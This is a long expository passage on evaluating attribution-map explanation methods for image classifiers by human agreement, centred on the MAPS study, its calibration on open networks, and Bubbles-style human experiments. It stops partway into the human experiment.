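# Ranking explanation methods by human agreement when the model cannot be opened

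## What is being ranked, and what can be seen from outside

An explanation method takes a machine learning model and one of its inputs and returns an account of what drove the output. For an image classifier, a program that attaches a label such as "dog" to a photograph, the account is usually an attribution map, which scores each pixel by how much it contributed to the label. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods over the past decade or so, and their maps often disagree for the same label. One way to choose among the methods is to rank them by human agreement, or how closely their explanations match what people use, mark or approve. Some versions of this test work on commercial models that outsiders cannot open. Vision scientists have applied the same idea to human observers, whose internals are also inaccessible, though for a different reason.

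### One image, several maps

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a dog lying next to a ball, and an engineer wants to know which part of the picture produced the label. The engineer runs three explanation methods on the same network and photograph. The first returns a scatter of bright dots along the dog's outline, the second returns a soft blob over the head, and the third marks the head and half of the ball.

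In *MAPS*, Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) measured how much the map of an image changes when only the explanation method changes, and when only the training run changes. Using twelve explanation methods and eleven network designs, they found that switching the method changed the map much more than retraining the network did.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the results disagree. On photographs, the methods integrated gradients and SmoothGrad produced maps with a rank correlation of 0.001, which is effectively zero, while LIME and KernelSHAP reached 0.90. The contrast is less informative than it looks, because the first pair scored single pixels and the second scored whole image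 segments. It is much easier to agree on the order of a few large segments than on the order of thousands of pixels.

Methods can even disagree about whether an input counted for or against a prediction. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, give the example of a neural network that predicts a patient has diabetes. According to SHAP, a widely used method that divides credit for a prediction among the inputs, the patient's body mass index counted against diabetes, but according to integrated gradients it counted in favour. A doctor who has to explain the prediction to the patient can't give both explanations. Auditors also worry about what Rawal and colleagues call fairwashing, where a company presents an explanation that makes a protected attribute such as race look unimportant although it determined the decision.

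So practitioners have to choose a method, and they have no settled way of doing it. In an online study by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses amounted to either an arbitrary rule, such as sticking with a favourite method, or not knowing what to do.

### Methods that need the internals and methods that need only queries

What a method requires from the model decides whether an outsider can use it. Saliency, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM require gradients or internal activations. Occlusion, LIME and RISE require only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and see outputs. (Much of the literature uses "black box" more loosely. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, apply it to any model whose logic is hard to follow, which covers deep networks that anybody can download.)

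Saliency, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced for image networks, is the simplest gradient method. For each pixel, it takes the derivative of the class score, which is how fast the score for "dog", for example, would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. For images close to the given photograph, the class score is roughly a weighted sum of the pixels, and the saliency map shows those weights.

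A derivative can mislead once the score has levelled off. If the network is already almost certain of "dog", a small change to the nose does nothing, and the nose gets a score near zero even if it did most of the work. Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), gets round this by starting from a neutral baseline image x′, often plain black, and moving in a straight line to the actual photograph x. It adds up the gradients met along the way:

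score of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the class score and α runs from 0 (baseline) to 1 (photograph). The pixel scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs on the photograph and the baseline. A weakness of the formula is that a black pixel scores zero against a black baseline, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, even if it is part of the black nose that the network used to recognize the dog.

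*Grad-CAM* (2016) works further inside the network, at a late layer that holds a stack of coarse grids, each recording where in the picture some learned feature responded. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, then adds the grids together. Because the grids are coarse, the resulting maps look like soft blobs. An outsider could in principle approximate saliency by slightly changing one pixel value at a time, which would take about 150,000 queries for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. But queries can't directly reveal the activations that Grad-CAM combines.

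Occlusion needs no such access. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. Suppose a photograph is divided into four patches, and the classifier gives the intact photograph a score of 0.90 for "dog". The experimenter then greys out each patch in turn, records the new score, and restores the patch before moving on to the next.

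| Patch greyed out | Score for "dog" | Drop from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Top left (head) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Top right (wall) | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Bottom left (body) | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Bottom right (ball) | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The last column is the attribution map, which took five queries to compute. The head matters most and the wall hardly at all. The ball has a negative value because the score rises when the ball disappears, so the ball was evidence for something else. In a real example from Zeiler and Fergus, covering a dog's face while leaving the ball visible changed their network's top label from "pomeranian" to "tennis ball".

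Covering one patch at a time can miss patches the model relies on. If the head alone is enough for the label, and so is the body alone, covering either one leaves the score near 0.90, and the map shows both patches as unimportant. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) reports the same problem with text classifiers. Removing single words often left a decision tree's output unchanged, so the procedure missed words the tree depended on.

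Their own method, LIME, hides several parts at once. It divides the image into superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels), greys out random combinations of them, and queries the model on each altered image. It then fits a simple linear formula to the answers. If z′ lists which superpixels are visible (1) or grey (0), f(z) is the model's score for that altered image, and π(z) is a weight that is larger for images closer to the original, LIME looks for the coefficients w that minimise

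Σ π(z) × (f(z) − w·z′)²

while keeping only a limited number of them. The coefficients are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the image, no linear formula may describe it faithfully.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) drops the linear formula and defines a pixel's importance as the average class score over all random masks that leave the pixel visible. Eight of the four-patch photograph's sixteen possible masks keep the head, so the head's value is the mean of those eight scores. For real images, Petsiuk and colleagues used a seven-by-seven grid. That grid allows about 560 trillion masks, so they sampled 4,000 per image for one network and 8,000 for another.

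Each of these procedures involves choices that its user may never notice. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) took a network that detects floods in radar images and varied only the shape and size of the hidden patch and what they filled it with. These changes alone produced contradictory maps. Even a grey fill is not neutral in radar data, because pixel values carry physical meaning.

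Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, go further and argue that it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting maps is correct, because methods differ in what counts as an absent feature, in the baseline, in the path from baseline to input, and in which altered inputs count as nearby. This is a serious objection to any ranking of methods. Occlusion with a grey fill and integrated gradients from a black baseline measure different quantities, and each may be accurate for the quantity it measures. A ranking therefore needs a stated purpose, such as finding the pixels people need to recognise the object.

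### Human agreement and faithfulness

Faithfulness is how correctly an explanation reports what the model relied on, whether or not people find it sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticized researchers for confusing it with plausibility, their term for how convincing an explanation is to people. Human agreement is slightly broader than plausibility because it also includes how well an explanation matches the pixels people use when they haven't been asked to judge an explanation.

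A high score for human agreement does not always mean that an explanation is faithful to the model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. If this classifier mistook a husky in the snow for a wolf, a map marking the snow would be faithful but score badly against a human outline of the animal, while a map marking the ears and muzzle would score well despite being false.

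The faithful explanation also helped people notice the classifier's fault. Ribeiro and colleagues showed the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students with training in machine learning, at first without explanations. Ten trusted the classifier, and twelve mentioned snow as a possible feature. After the students saw explanations that pointed to the snow, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Ranking explanations by their overlap with the animal would have placed the map that hid this fault higher.

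If the classifier had used ears and muzzles, the same map would have matched human judgement and been faithful to the model. Human agreement can be used to judge faithfulness only when the model relies on roughly the same evidence as people do, and agreement alone cannot establish that. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

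Nobody can read a network's reasons directly, even with access to all its weights. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Researchers assess it through measurable proxies, and their conclusions vary with the task and the model. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, takes a typical approach. It measures human agreement by how much the words in the explanation overlap with those that annotators marked, and faithfulness by how much the model's confidence falls when the explanation's words are removed, a form of deletion test. Other faithfulness tests require retraining the model without the supposedly important features, but Krishna and colleagues point out that people often need explanations in situations where they have no access to the model. Human agreement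 is appealing partly because measuring it requires only the explanation and the annotations.

### Three meanings of "without model internals"

Studies differ in how much access to the model they need for the ranking, so a claim that a method ranked best "without access to the model's internals" can describe three quite different situations.

An outsider can run a query-only method on the closed model itself and compare the maps with human data. Petsiuk and colleagues tested RISE this way, but on open networks so that they could include gradient-based methods. They counted how often the highest point of a map fell inside the box that people had drawn around the object. On one standard set of photographs, RISE scored 87% for the VGG16 network, against 80% for the best method that used the network's internals. For ResNet50 it scored 89%, just behind the top method's 91%. The great advantage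 of this approach is that the maps describe the model in question. Its drawbacks are that it excludes methods that need gradients, and that each map may take thousands of queries to an interface that may not return scores at all. Petsiuk and colleagues also warned against relying too heavily on the boxes, because a map that correctly marks the road loses points if the network recognises a car partly by the road.

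Muzellec and colleagues study a target system, which can be a person, an animal or a closed model, by using an open network as a stand-in, called the reference model. They can observe only the target's behaviour. They compute attribution maps on the reference model, use them to make images that show only the highest-ranked pixels, and compare how well the two systems recognise these images. Because only the target is closed, they can use any explanation method, including saliency and integrated gradients. But each map describes the reference model, so applying it to the target requires assuming that two systems which succeed and fail on the same images do so because of the same pixels.

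The least demanding arrangement requires no access to the model being explained. People judge a finished explanation, or a scorer does, meaning a second model trained to predict people's judgments. A chatbot's written justification for its answer can be judged this way without querying the chatbot again, but nothing in the process ties the justification to the computation behind the answer. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a convincing rationale is evidence of skill at producing rationales and does not identify the source of the decision.

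Measuring whether an explanation helps people, instead of whether they like it, does not solve this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights accurately described the model's reasoning.

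### Comparing two systems image by image

With a reference model and a target system, the comparison has to run through behaviour. Researchers record how often each system recognises each image and then correlate the two lists. This image-by-image correlation is called consistency. The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the accuracies themselves and compares only their order. Take five images:

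| Image | Reference accuracy | Rank | Target accuracy | Rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 4 | 0.6 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 0.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 0.5 | 5 | 0.7 | 3 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 10. For n images without ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6 × (that sum) / (n(n² − 1)), which gives 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relation. Both systems have an average accuracy of exactly 0.7, so comparing averages would have shown no difference between them. The correlation shows that different images are hard for each system.

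Five images are far too few for a conclusion, because 27 of the 120 possible orders of the target's ranks give a correlation of 0.5 or more. With 40 images, the number in the human experiments of Muzellec and colleagues, chance would produce such a value less than once in a thousand times. The meaning of the correlation also depends on what is being ranked. Krishna and colleagues used the same statistic to compare the order of pixels in two maps, and a correlation of 0.5 between two maps is a different finding from the same correlation between two lists of accuracies.

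Human accuracies are also noisy. Muzellec and colleagues collected at least 36 responses per masked image. If people recognise an image 80% of the time in the long run, an estimate from 36 responses will typically be off by six or seven percentage points, so two images of similar difficulty can easily swap places. Even a perfect model of human vision would then fall short of a correlation of 1.

Split-half reliability measures how much noise affects the accuracies. Muzellec and colleagues randomly divide the responses to each image into two halves, compute a list of accuracies from each half, and correlate the two lists. They repeat this 100 times and average the correlations to get r. Each list uses only half the data, so r understates the reliability of the full set. They correct it with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), which turns an r of 0.6 into 1.2/1.6 = 0.75.

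The noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect model could reach with such data, is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. A network that always gives the same output for the same image has a reliability of 1, so its ceiling against human data with a reliability of 0.75 is √0.75, or about 0.87. A measured consistency of 0.5 is then 58% of what was attainable. (A commercial chatbot that can answer the same question differently on two occasions does not get the 1 for free, and its reliability needs measuring too.)

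All the human data sets in the study by Muzellec and colleagues had reliabilities above 0.8, so the ceiling is above 0.89 when they compare a network with people. When they compare people on masked images with people on intact ones, both lists are noisy, and the ceiling is only guaranteed to be above 0.8. Equal raw correlations in the two comparisons might therefore not mean equally good matches.

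## Calibration on open models: can behaviour stand in for explanations?

Nobody can compute attribution maps for a person or a commercial model, so nobody can check for these targets whether similar behaviour on masked images goes with similar maps. Muzellec and colleagues therefore checked it on pairs of open networks. They treated one network in each pair as closed, used behaviour to predict which explanation methods would give the two networks similar maps, and then opened the closed network to check the predictions. This models-only test is the calibration step of their full procedure, MAPS (Masked Attribution-based Probing of Strategies).

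### The procedure

For each target network, the calibration goes like this:

1. Show the unaltered photographs to all the networks. Choose as the reference model the network whose image-by-image accuracies correlate best with the target's.
2. Compute the reference model's attribution map for every photograph, once with each explanation method.
3. Turn each map into explanation-masked images (EMIs), which keep only the highest-ranked pixels and replace the rest with grey. Do this at 12 pixel budgets: 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 and 50% of the image.
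4. Show the same EMIs to both networks. For each method and budget, correlate their image-by-image accuracies.
5. Open the target, compute its maps, and measure how similar they are to the reference model's maps under each method.
6. At each budget, check whether the methods that made the two networks behave most alike are also the methods that gave them the most similar maps.

Steps 1 to 4 use only the target's answers, so they would also work with a person or a closed model. Steps 5 and 6 are the check.

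A network gives the same answer to the same photograph every time, so its accuracy on a single image can only be 0 or 1. MAPS therefore uses a more graded score, which appears in an earlier master's thesis by one of the team, *Probing Human Visual Strategies Using Explainability Methods for Artificial Neural Networks* (Al-Ghetaa, 2024). For each wrong category, the formula divides the probability of the correct category by the combined probability of the correct and the wrong one, then averages the results over all the wrong categories. Suppose a network is shown an elephant and assigns 0.60 to "elephant", 0.20 to "bear" and 0.025 to each of eight other categories. Its score against "bear" is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, its score against each of the others is 0.60/0.625 = 0.96, and the average is about 0.94. This imitates a task that people can also do, choosing between two objects after a glimpse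 of the picture.

To build an EMI, Muzellec and colleagues take the absolute value of every score in the map, rescale each colour channel to run from 0 to 1, and keep the pixels above a percentile cutoff. In a 224 by 224 image, the 1% budget leaves about 500 pixels. Because of the absolute values, an EMI shows whatever moved the network's answer most, in either direction. In the earlier occlusion example, an EMI that kept three of the four patches would include the ball as well as the dog's head and body, even though the ball counted against "dog".

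For step 5 they define the similarity of the two networks' maps under a given method as

similarity = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1 / (‖Aᵢ − Bᵢ‖₂ + ε)

Here Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the reference model's and the target's maps of image i, and N is the number of images. The double bars stand for the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared pixel differences between the two maps. The constant ε is 10⁻⁸ and prevents division by zero. Muzellec and colleagues call the resulting order of methods the ground truth. This order is based on how much the two networks' maps resemble each other and does not yet show whether either map is correct.

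Step 6 is a correlation between a list of correlations and a list of similarities. Here are invented values for four methods and two budgets:

| Method | Map similarity | Behavioural correlation, 5% budget | Behavioural correlation, 20% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

The ranking in the 5% column has a Spearman correlation of 0.6 with the ranking by map similarity, and the ranking in the 20% column has a correlation of 0.8. The real study has 12 rows, one for each method, and 12 columns, one for each budget, so each target yields 12 such correlations, and Muzellec and colleagues report the highest.

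### Networks, methods and photographs

The study covers 11 networks, from AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep learning boom in vision, to ConvNeXt and two vision transformers. All had public weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Muzellec and colleagues retrained only the final layer, on 1,400 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, so the networks could sort images into ten categories such as bear, chair and plane.

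They tested on 200 other COCO photographs, 20 per category. They set aside 40 of these for experiments with people and split the remaining 160 in half at random, 20 times over. In each split, they used one half to choose the reference models and the best and worst methods, and the other half to evaluate those choices. Making an EMI for every combination of test photograph, network, method and budget produces 316,800 images, which is too many to show human participants but manageable for networks.

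The 12 explanation methods come from a public software library and fall into a few families:

- Saliency, the plain gradient, and Noise Tunnel Saliency, better known as SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the photograph many times, computes a saliency map for each noisy copy, and averages the maps.
- Input×Gradient, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, together with a noise-averaged version of it and two relatives, integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP.
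- Deconvolution, which runs the network's operations backwards from the output to the pixels and keeps only positive signals, a noise-averaged version of it, and guided backpropagation, which follows gradients backwards but discards the negative ones.
- Occlusion, feature ablation and feature permutation, which cover, switch off or shuffle parts of what the network receives.

The earlier finding that maps change more with the method than with the training run comes from these same networks. If the retrained copies followed the recipe above, they shared every layer except the last, so their maps were bound to look alike. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) compares networks with the same architecture but different training conditions and finds that they can produce distinct explanations. The choice of method clearly matters a great deal, but retraining a network from scratch might matter more than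 that earlier finding suggests.

### What the networks showed

ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, is the worked example. Its closest match on unaltered photographs was VGG19, with a correlation of 0.74. For this pair, Muzellec and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 at the best budget between the behavioural order of the 12 methods and the order of map similarity. They report that the behavioural order recovered the true order for most of the 11 targets.

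They ranked the methods overall by averaging the behavioural correlations from step 4 over all the pairs of networks. From highest to lowest, the ranking was Noise Tunnel Saliency (0.73), Input×Gradient, integrated gradients, noise-averaged Input×Gradient, guided backpropagation, Gradient SHAP, plain saliency, occlusion, feature permutation, feature ablation, noise-averaged Deconvolution and Deconvolution (0.66).

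The 12 methods fall within a narrow range. Adjacent methods in the ranking differ by 0.006 on average, while a single correlation near 0.7 across 80 photographs has a standard error of about 0.06. Averaging over pairs of networks reduces the error, but by less than it would if the pairs were independent, because every pair uses the same photographs.

In a paired comparison across networks and budgets, Noise Tunnel Saliency preserved the behaviour seen on intact photographs better than Deconvolution did (p < 0.001). So the top and bottom of the ranking probably differ, but the order of the ten methods between them could easily change with another set of photographs.

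The absolute level of the correlations also needs a baseline. ResNet-50 and VGG19 correlated at 0.74 even without a mask. Some photographs are harder than others for every network, and that alone would make two networks agree on masked versions, whichever pixels the mask keeps. Masks of randomly chosen pixels would show how much of the 0.66 to 0.73 comes from this shared difficulty, but Muzellec and colleagues report no such control.

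### Earlier versions and the grey background

The team had found similar correlations before. In *Evaluating the Alignment of Machine and Human Explanations in Visual Object Recognition*, a conference poster from May 2024, Alghetaa, Kornblith and Kar made EMIs from ResNet-50's maps and showed them to ResNet-50 and AlexNet. The ranking of the methods by behaviour correlated at 0.65 with their ranking by map similarity. (The poster calls the network that supplies the maps the target, and MAPS swapped the two networks' names.) *Probing Human Visual Strategies Using Interpretability Methods for Artificial Neural Networks*, a conference paper from the same year, extended the test to EMIs from six networks and ten explanation methods and found correlations of about 0.7.

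In both the conference paper and Al-Ghetaa's thesis, the team also tried the reverse mask, which removes the highest-ranked pixels and keeps the rest. These negative EMIs recovered the order of map similarity less well, and the team dropped them. Muzellec and colleagues describe EMIs as a test of whether the marked pixels are both sufficient and necessary for recognition. Without the reverse mask, EMIs can only show that the pixels are sufficient, because testing whether they are necessary requires removing them.

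If sufficiency is the standard, methods designed specifically to achieve it are the most natural candidates. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) search for the most compact soft mask that preserves a network's output. MAPS has not ranked their method, and Muzellec and colleagues acknowledge their fixed library of methods as one of their study's limitations.

Al-Ghetaa also worried that the grey background could reveal an object's shape. If a mask keeps the pixels along a dog's outline and greys out everything else, a network could recognise the dog's silhouette even if the pixels inside it carried little information. He therefore repeated the model-to-model test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with a phase-scrambled background, an image that keeps the texture statistics of a photograph but contains no recognisable objects. The error bars shrank and the general pattern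 stayed the same. He concluded that phase-scrambled backgrounds would have been the better choice but that the results with grey were usable. This is reassuring about the grey background, which MAPS kept, but the check covers only one pair of networks.

### The best of twelve budgets

A correlation of 0.70 between two lists of 12 seems strong. If behaviour were unrelated to map similarity, the correlation would average zero with a standard deviation of 1/√11, or about 0.30, and would reach 0.70 less than once in a hundred tries.

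But the 0.70 is the best of 12 correlations, one for each pixel budget. If those 12 were independent, the best of them would average about 0.49 by chance and would reach 0.70 roughly 7% of the time. Both figures are too high, because the EMI at 25% contains every pixel of the EMI at 20%, so neighbouring budgets tend to give similar correlations, and the best of 12 similar numbers is not much higher than any one of them. The average best correlation expected by chance is therefore somewhere between 0 and 0.49.

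The methods are also related, which makes the problem worse. In the overall ranking, Deconvolution and its noise-averaged version take the bottom two places, and the three methods that cover, switch off or shuffle features take the three places above them. If the 12 methods behave more like four families, the standard deviation of a chance correlation is closer to 0.58, the value for a list of four. Averaging over 20 splits makes the result depend less on the choice of photographs, but it doesn't help with this problem because every split uses the same 12 methods.

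Muzellec and colleagues say openly that they take the maximum. They present it as a demonstration that each target has at least one budget at which behaviour tracks map similarity, and they can add that the pattern holds for most of their targets and that earlier versions gave similar values. Those are fair points, although the earlier versions used the same image collection and many of the same networks and methods. But the calibration needs the target's maps to pick the best budget, and a closed target doesn't provide them. Someone who applies MAPS to a commercial model has to use a budget that worked on other networks and hope that it carries over.

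Two checks would settle most of this. One is to choose the budget on some target networks and report the correlation on the others. The other is to shuffle the method labels in the list of map similarities thousands of times, take the best of the 12 correlations each time, and count how often it reaches 0.70. Neither requires new experiments, and the team has published its data and code.

### Comparing distances between methods

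The ranking by map similarity also has a problem, because it depends on the scale of each method's maps. Suppose a method's maps of one photograph differ between two networks by 0.1 at each of 100 pixels. The L2 distance is 1 and the similarity is 1. If another method returns the same maps multiplied by 100, the distance is 100 and the similarity is 0.01. The two methods rank the pixels identically and produce identical EMIs, but the first appears a hundred times better at giving the networks similar maps.

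Explanation methods do differ in scale like this. Al-Ghetaa gives the example of one method with values from −1 to 1 and another from 0 to 250. He also noticed that gradient methods give every pixel some small value, and that thousands of these values together can dominate the distance. *The Generalizability of Explanations* (2023) similarly objects that extreme values can distort L1 and L2 distances, and that these distances count pixels with little attribution as much as pixels with a lot.

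Al-Ghetaa's solution was to rescale the maps to a common range and compare EMIs instead of raw maps. He tested this with a measure he invented, called sharpness. For each photograph, he compared the distance between two methods' maps of it with the average distance from one method's map to the other method's maps of different photographs. Sharpness is the share of photographs for which the first distance is smaller. It rose from 0.68 for raw maps to 0.99 for EMIs that kept half the pixels. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because two EMIs of one photograph contain pixels copied from that photograph. Even two random masks applied to a photograph of a dog would usually produce images more like each other than like a masked photograph of a plane.

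MAPS still determines the order of map similarity by comparing the maps themselves. Muzellec and colleagues say they standardised the maps when they compared methods with training runs, but they mention no such step for the similarity formula. If they standardised there too, scale would no longer be a problem, but the measure would still favour coarse methods for reasons that have little to do with what the networks rely on. The squared L2 distance between two standardised maps of n pixels is 2n(1 − r), where r is the ordinary correlation between the maps, and smooth, blob-like maps reach a high r much more easily than fine speckle does.

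The MAPS formula also inverts each distance before averaging, and this order can change the ranking. Suppose method P gives distances of 0.1 and 1.9 on two photographs, and method Q gives 0.5 on both. The average of the inverses is 5.3 for P and 2 for Q, so P ranks higher. The 2024 versions inverted the average distance instead, which gives 1 for P and 2 for Q, so Q ranks higher. Under the MAPS formula, a few photographs with nearly identical maps can therefore decide a method's rank.

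To defend the L2 distance, Muzellec and colleagues compared it with the L1 distance and with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to imitate human judgements of image similarity. L2 had a correlation of 0.68 with L1 and 0.51 with LPIPS. They describe the resulting orders as nearly identical, which overstates a correlation of 0.51. They ran this check on 50 images with one network and one method, so it can't show whether distances are comparable between methods, which the ranking requires.

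The EMIs provide a better defence. Masks depend only on the order of the pixels, so the scale of a map has no effect on behaviour. If scale alone determined the order of map similarity, there would be no particular reason to expect that order to correlate with behaviour, but it did. This could still be a coincidence, because there were only a handful of method families. An easy check would be to repeat the calibration with rank correlations between maps, which ignore scale.

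### Similar maps can both be wrong

An explanation method could ignore the network and return the edges in the photograph. Its maps for any two networks would be identical, so the distance would be zero and the similarity would be 1/ε, or 100 million. No method that depends on the network could score as high. The behavioural test might not detect this flaw either. The EMIs would look like line drawings, and two networks with similar training would probably succeed and fail on many of the same drawings. The method could then rank high on both lists, and including it could raise the correlation between them.

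Some real methods come close to this. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps at each stage. Saliency maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same even though the network had lost everything it had learned. Integrated gradients and Input×Gradient fell in between. Their positive and negative scores were scrambled almost at once, but maps of the absolute values still resembled the originals, and the outline of a bird remained visible.

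EMIs use absolute values, so MAPS discards the signs in integrated gradients and Input×Gradient maps, which were the part that responded most clearly to the network. These two methods and guided backpropagation are all in the top five of the MAPS ranking, above plain saliency, which passed the test.

SmoothGrad, the method MAPS ranked best, is easier to defend. Its maps change substantially when the weights are random, which the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts as passing the randomisation test. There were already reasons to distrust Deconvolution, which MAPS ranked worst. Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work which found that, under certain conditions, it partly reconstructs the input image. But the textbook points out that passing the test is only a necessary condition, since a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what the network relied on.

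Muzellec and colleagues also reply that EMIs keep working as the budget shrinks. For many combinations of network and method, accuracy stays high until the mask starts to cut into the highest-ranked pixels. They then tested their best and worst methods on people and monkeys. The plateau in accuracy shows that the highest-ranked pixels contain enough information to recognise the object. But an edge map might contain enough as well, and the network may have used something else when it saw the whole photograph.

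They also choose each reference model for its similarity to the target, so there is some reason to expect the two networks to use similar evidence. If they do, a good method should give them similar maps. But similar maps don't prove that the method is good or that the networks use similar evidence, and dissimilar maps are ambiguous too. Muzellec and colleagues take dissimilar maps as a sign that the networks rely on different evidence, but a noisy method would also produce them. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) describe the same difficulty in *Unifying VXAI* for people who inspect a single map, who cannot confidently tell whether a surprising map comes from a faulty explanation method or a flawed model.

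*Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models* (2021) provides the most favourable evidence for agreement across networks. It pools the maps of more than 80 networks by a kind of vote. The pooled maps line up with the outlines of the objects, and networks whose own maps are closer to the consensus classify more accurately. This link with accuracy would be hard to explain if the maps were unrelated to the networks. But the study uses agreement to compare networks, whereas MAPS uses it to compare methods. A method that outlined objects regardless of the network would also produce a consensus that matched those outlines.

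One remedy is to reward similarity between maps only when it is appropriate. *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020) does this with two measures. MeGe is high when a photograph's map stays similar after researchers retrain the network without that photograph. ReCo is high when networks that make contradictory predictions also have clearly different maps, since, as *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) argues, the same explanation cannot account for two different outcomes. An edge detector would get a perfect score on MeGe and fail ReCo, because its map is the same whether the network answers "dog" or "chair". MAPS has no counterpart to ReCo. It could add one by including pairs of networks that behave very differently, or a network with random weights, and marking down any method whose maps stay similar for those pairs.

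## Experiments in which people recognise masked images

The calibration used only networks. In the next part of their study, Muzellec and colleagues replaced the target network with people, so the evidence has to come from what people still recognise when most of a photograph is missing.

If a map marks the pixels that people use, people who see only those pixels should have about the same accuracy as they did with the whole photograph. Their consistency should also be high, meaning that they succeed and fail on the same photographs with and without the mask. For example, if people almost always recognise an intact elephant but often miss a small bird in a tree, a mask that keeps what they relied on should leave the elephant easy to recognise and the bird hard.

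Accuracy alone can't show which pixels people use, because people can recognise an object from parts they would normally ignore. Someone who usually recognises a dog by its face can probably still recognise it from the tail and legs if nothing else is visible.

### Bubbles

Vision scientists studied which parts of a picture people use to recognise objects long before anyone needed to explain deep networks. One of their standard tools is Bubbles, which Gosselin and Schyns introduced in 2001. The experimenter covers a picture with an opaque mask, opens a few small round windows at random positions, and records whether the observer still recognises the object. The technique requires neither language nor access to the observer's internals. *Object similarity affects the perceptual strategy underlying invariant visual object recognition* applied it to rats that had learned to lick a sensor on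 the left or right to report which of two objects they saw.

In *Invariant object recognition is a personalized selection of invariant features in humans*, the experimenters turned the answers into a map by adding up the masks from correct trials and dividing, pixel by pixel, by the sum of all the masks. If every window is either fully open or closed, this comes to

importance of a pixel = correct trials with the pixel visible / all trials with the pixel visible

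In a hypothetical set of 100 trials, an observer chooses between "dog" and another animal. The observer gets 45 right out of the 50 trials in which the dog's head is visible, and 25 right out of the other 50, which is no better than guessing. The head therefore scores 45/50 = 0.90. The wall behind the dog is also visible in half the trials, but the observer gets 35 right with it and 35 without it, so it scores 0.70, the observer's overall average.

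RISE does the same calculation on a network, with class scores in place of right and wrong answers. In effect, vision scientists were using a black-box explanation method on people 17 years before RISE. *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* later applied Bubbles to classifiers built on the layers of a network, to compare the classifiers' strategies with those of rats.

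Random windows are wasteful, because many of them open onto nothing useful. Muzellec and colleagues made 50 masks per photograph, each with 20 soft-edged windows, and report that reliable maps for 40 photographs took about 10,000 masked pictures and 36,000 trials. That is 900 trials per photograph, compared with about 100 to measure how well people recognise the intact photograph. (These figures don't quite fit together. Fifty masks for each of 40 photographs makes 2,000 pictures, whereas 10,000 would cover all 200 test photographs. If the trials covered all 200, the cost would be 180 per photograph.)

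In *Troubles with bubbles* (2004), Murray and Gold objected that seeing a picture only through the small windows of Bubbles could lead people to use strategies they wouldn't use on the whole picture. They also argued that an older technique, which adds random visual noise to a picture and records which noise patterns change the answer, describes an observer's strategy more completely. Gosselin and Schyns rejected both points in a reply the same year. The first objection applies equally to EMIs, since a person who sees 5% of a photograph may look for cues that nobody needs when the whole photograph is visible. Agreement between EMIs and Bubbles could therefore partly reflect an effect that both kinds of mask have on the viewer.

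### The human experiment in MAPS

Participants worked online. In each trial, they saw a picture for 100 milliseconds and a grey screen for another 100, then chose between two objects. The picture disappeared before they could move their eyes to a second spot, so the answer depended on a single glance. Accuracy for each photograph is the average over the nine possible wrong options, and guessing gives about 0.5.

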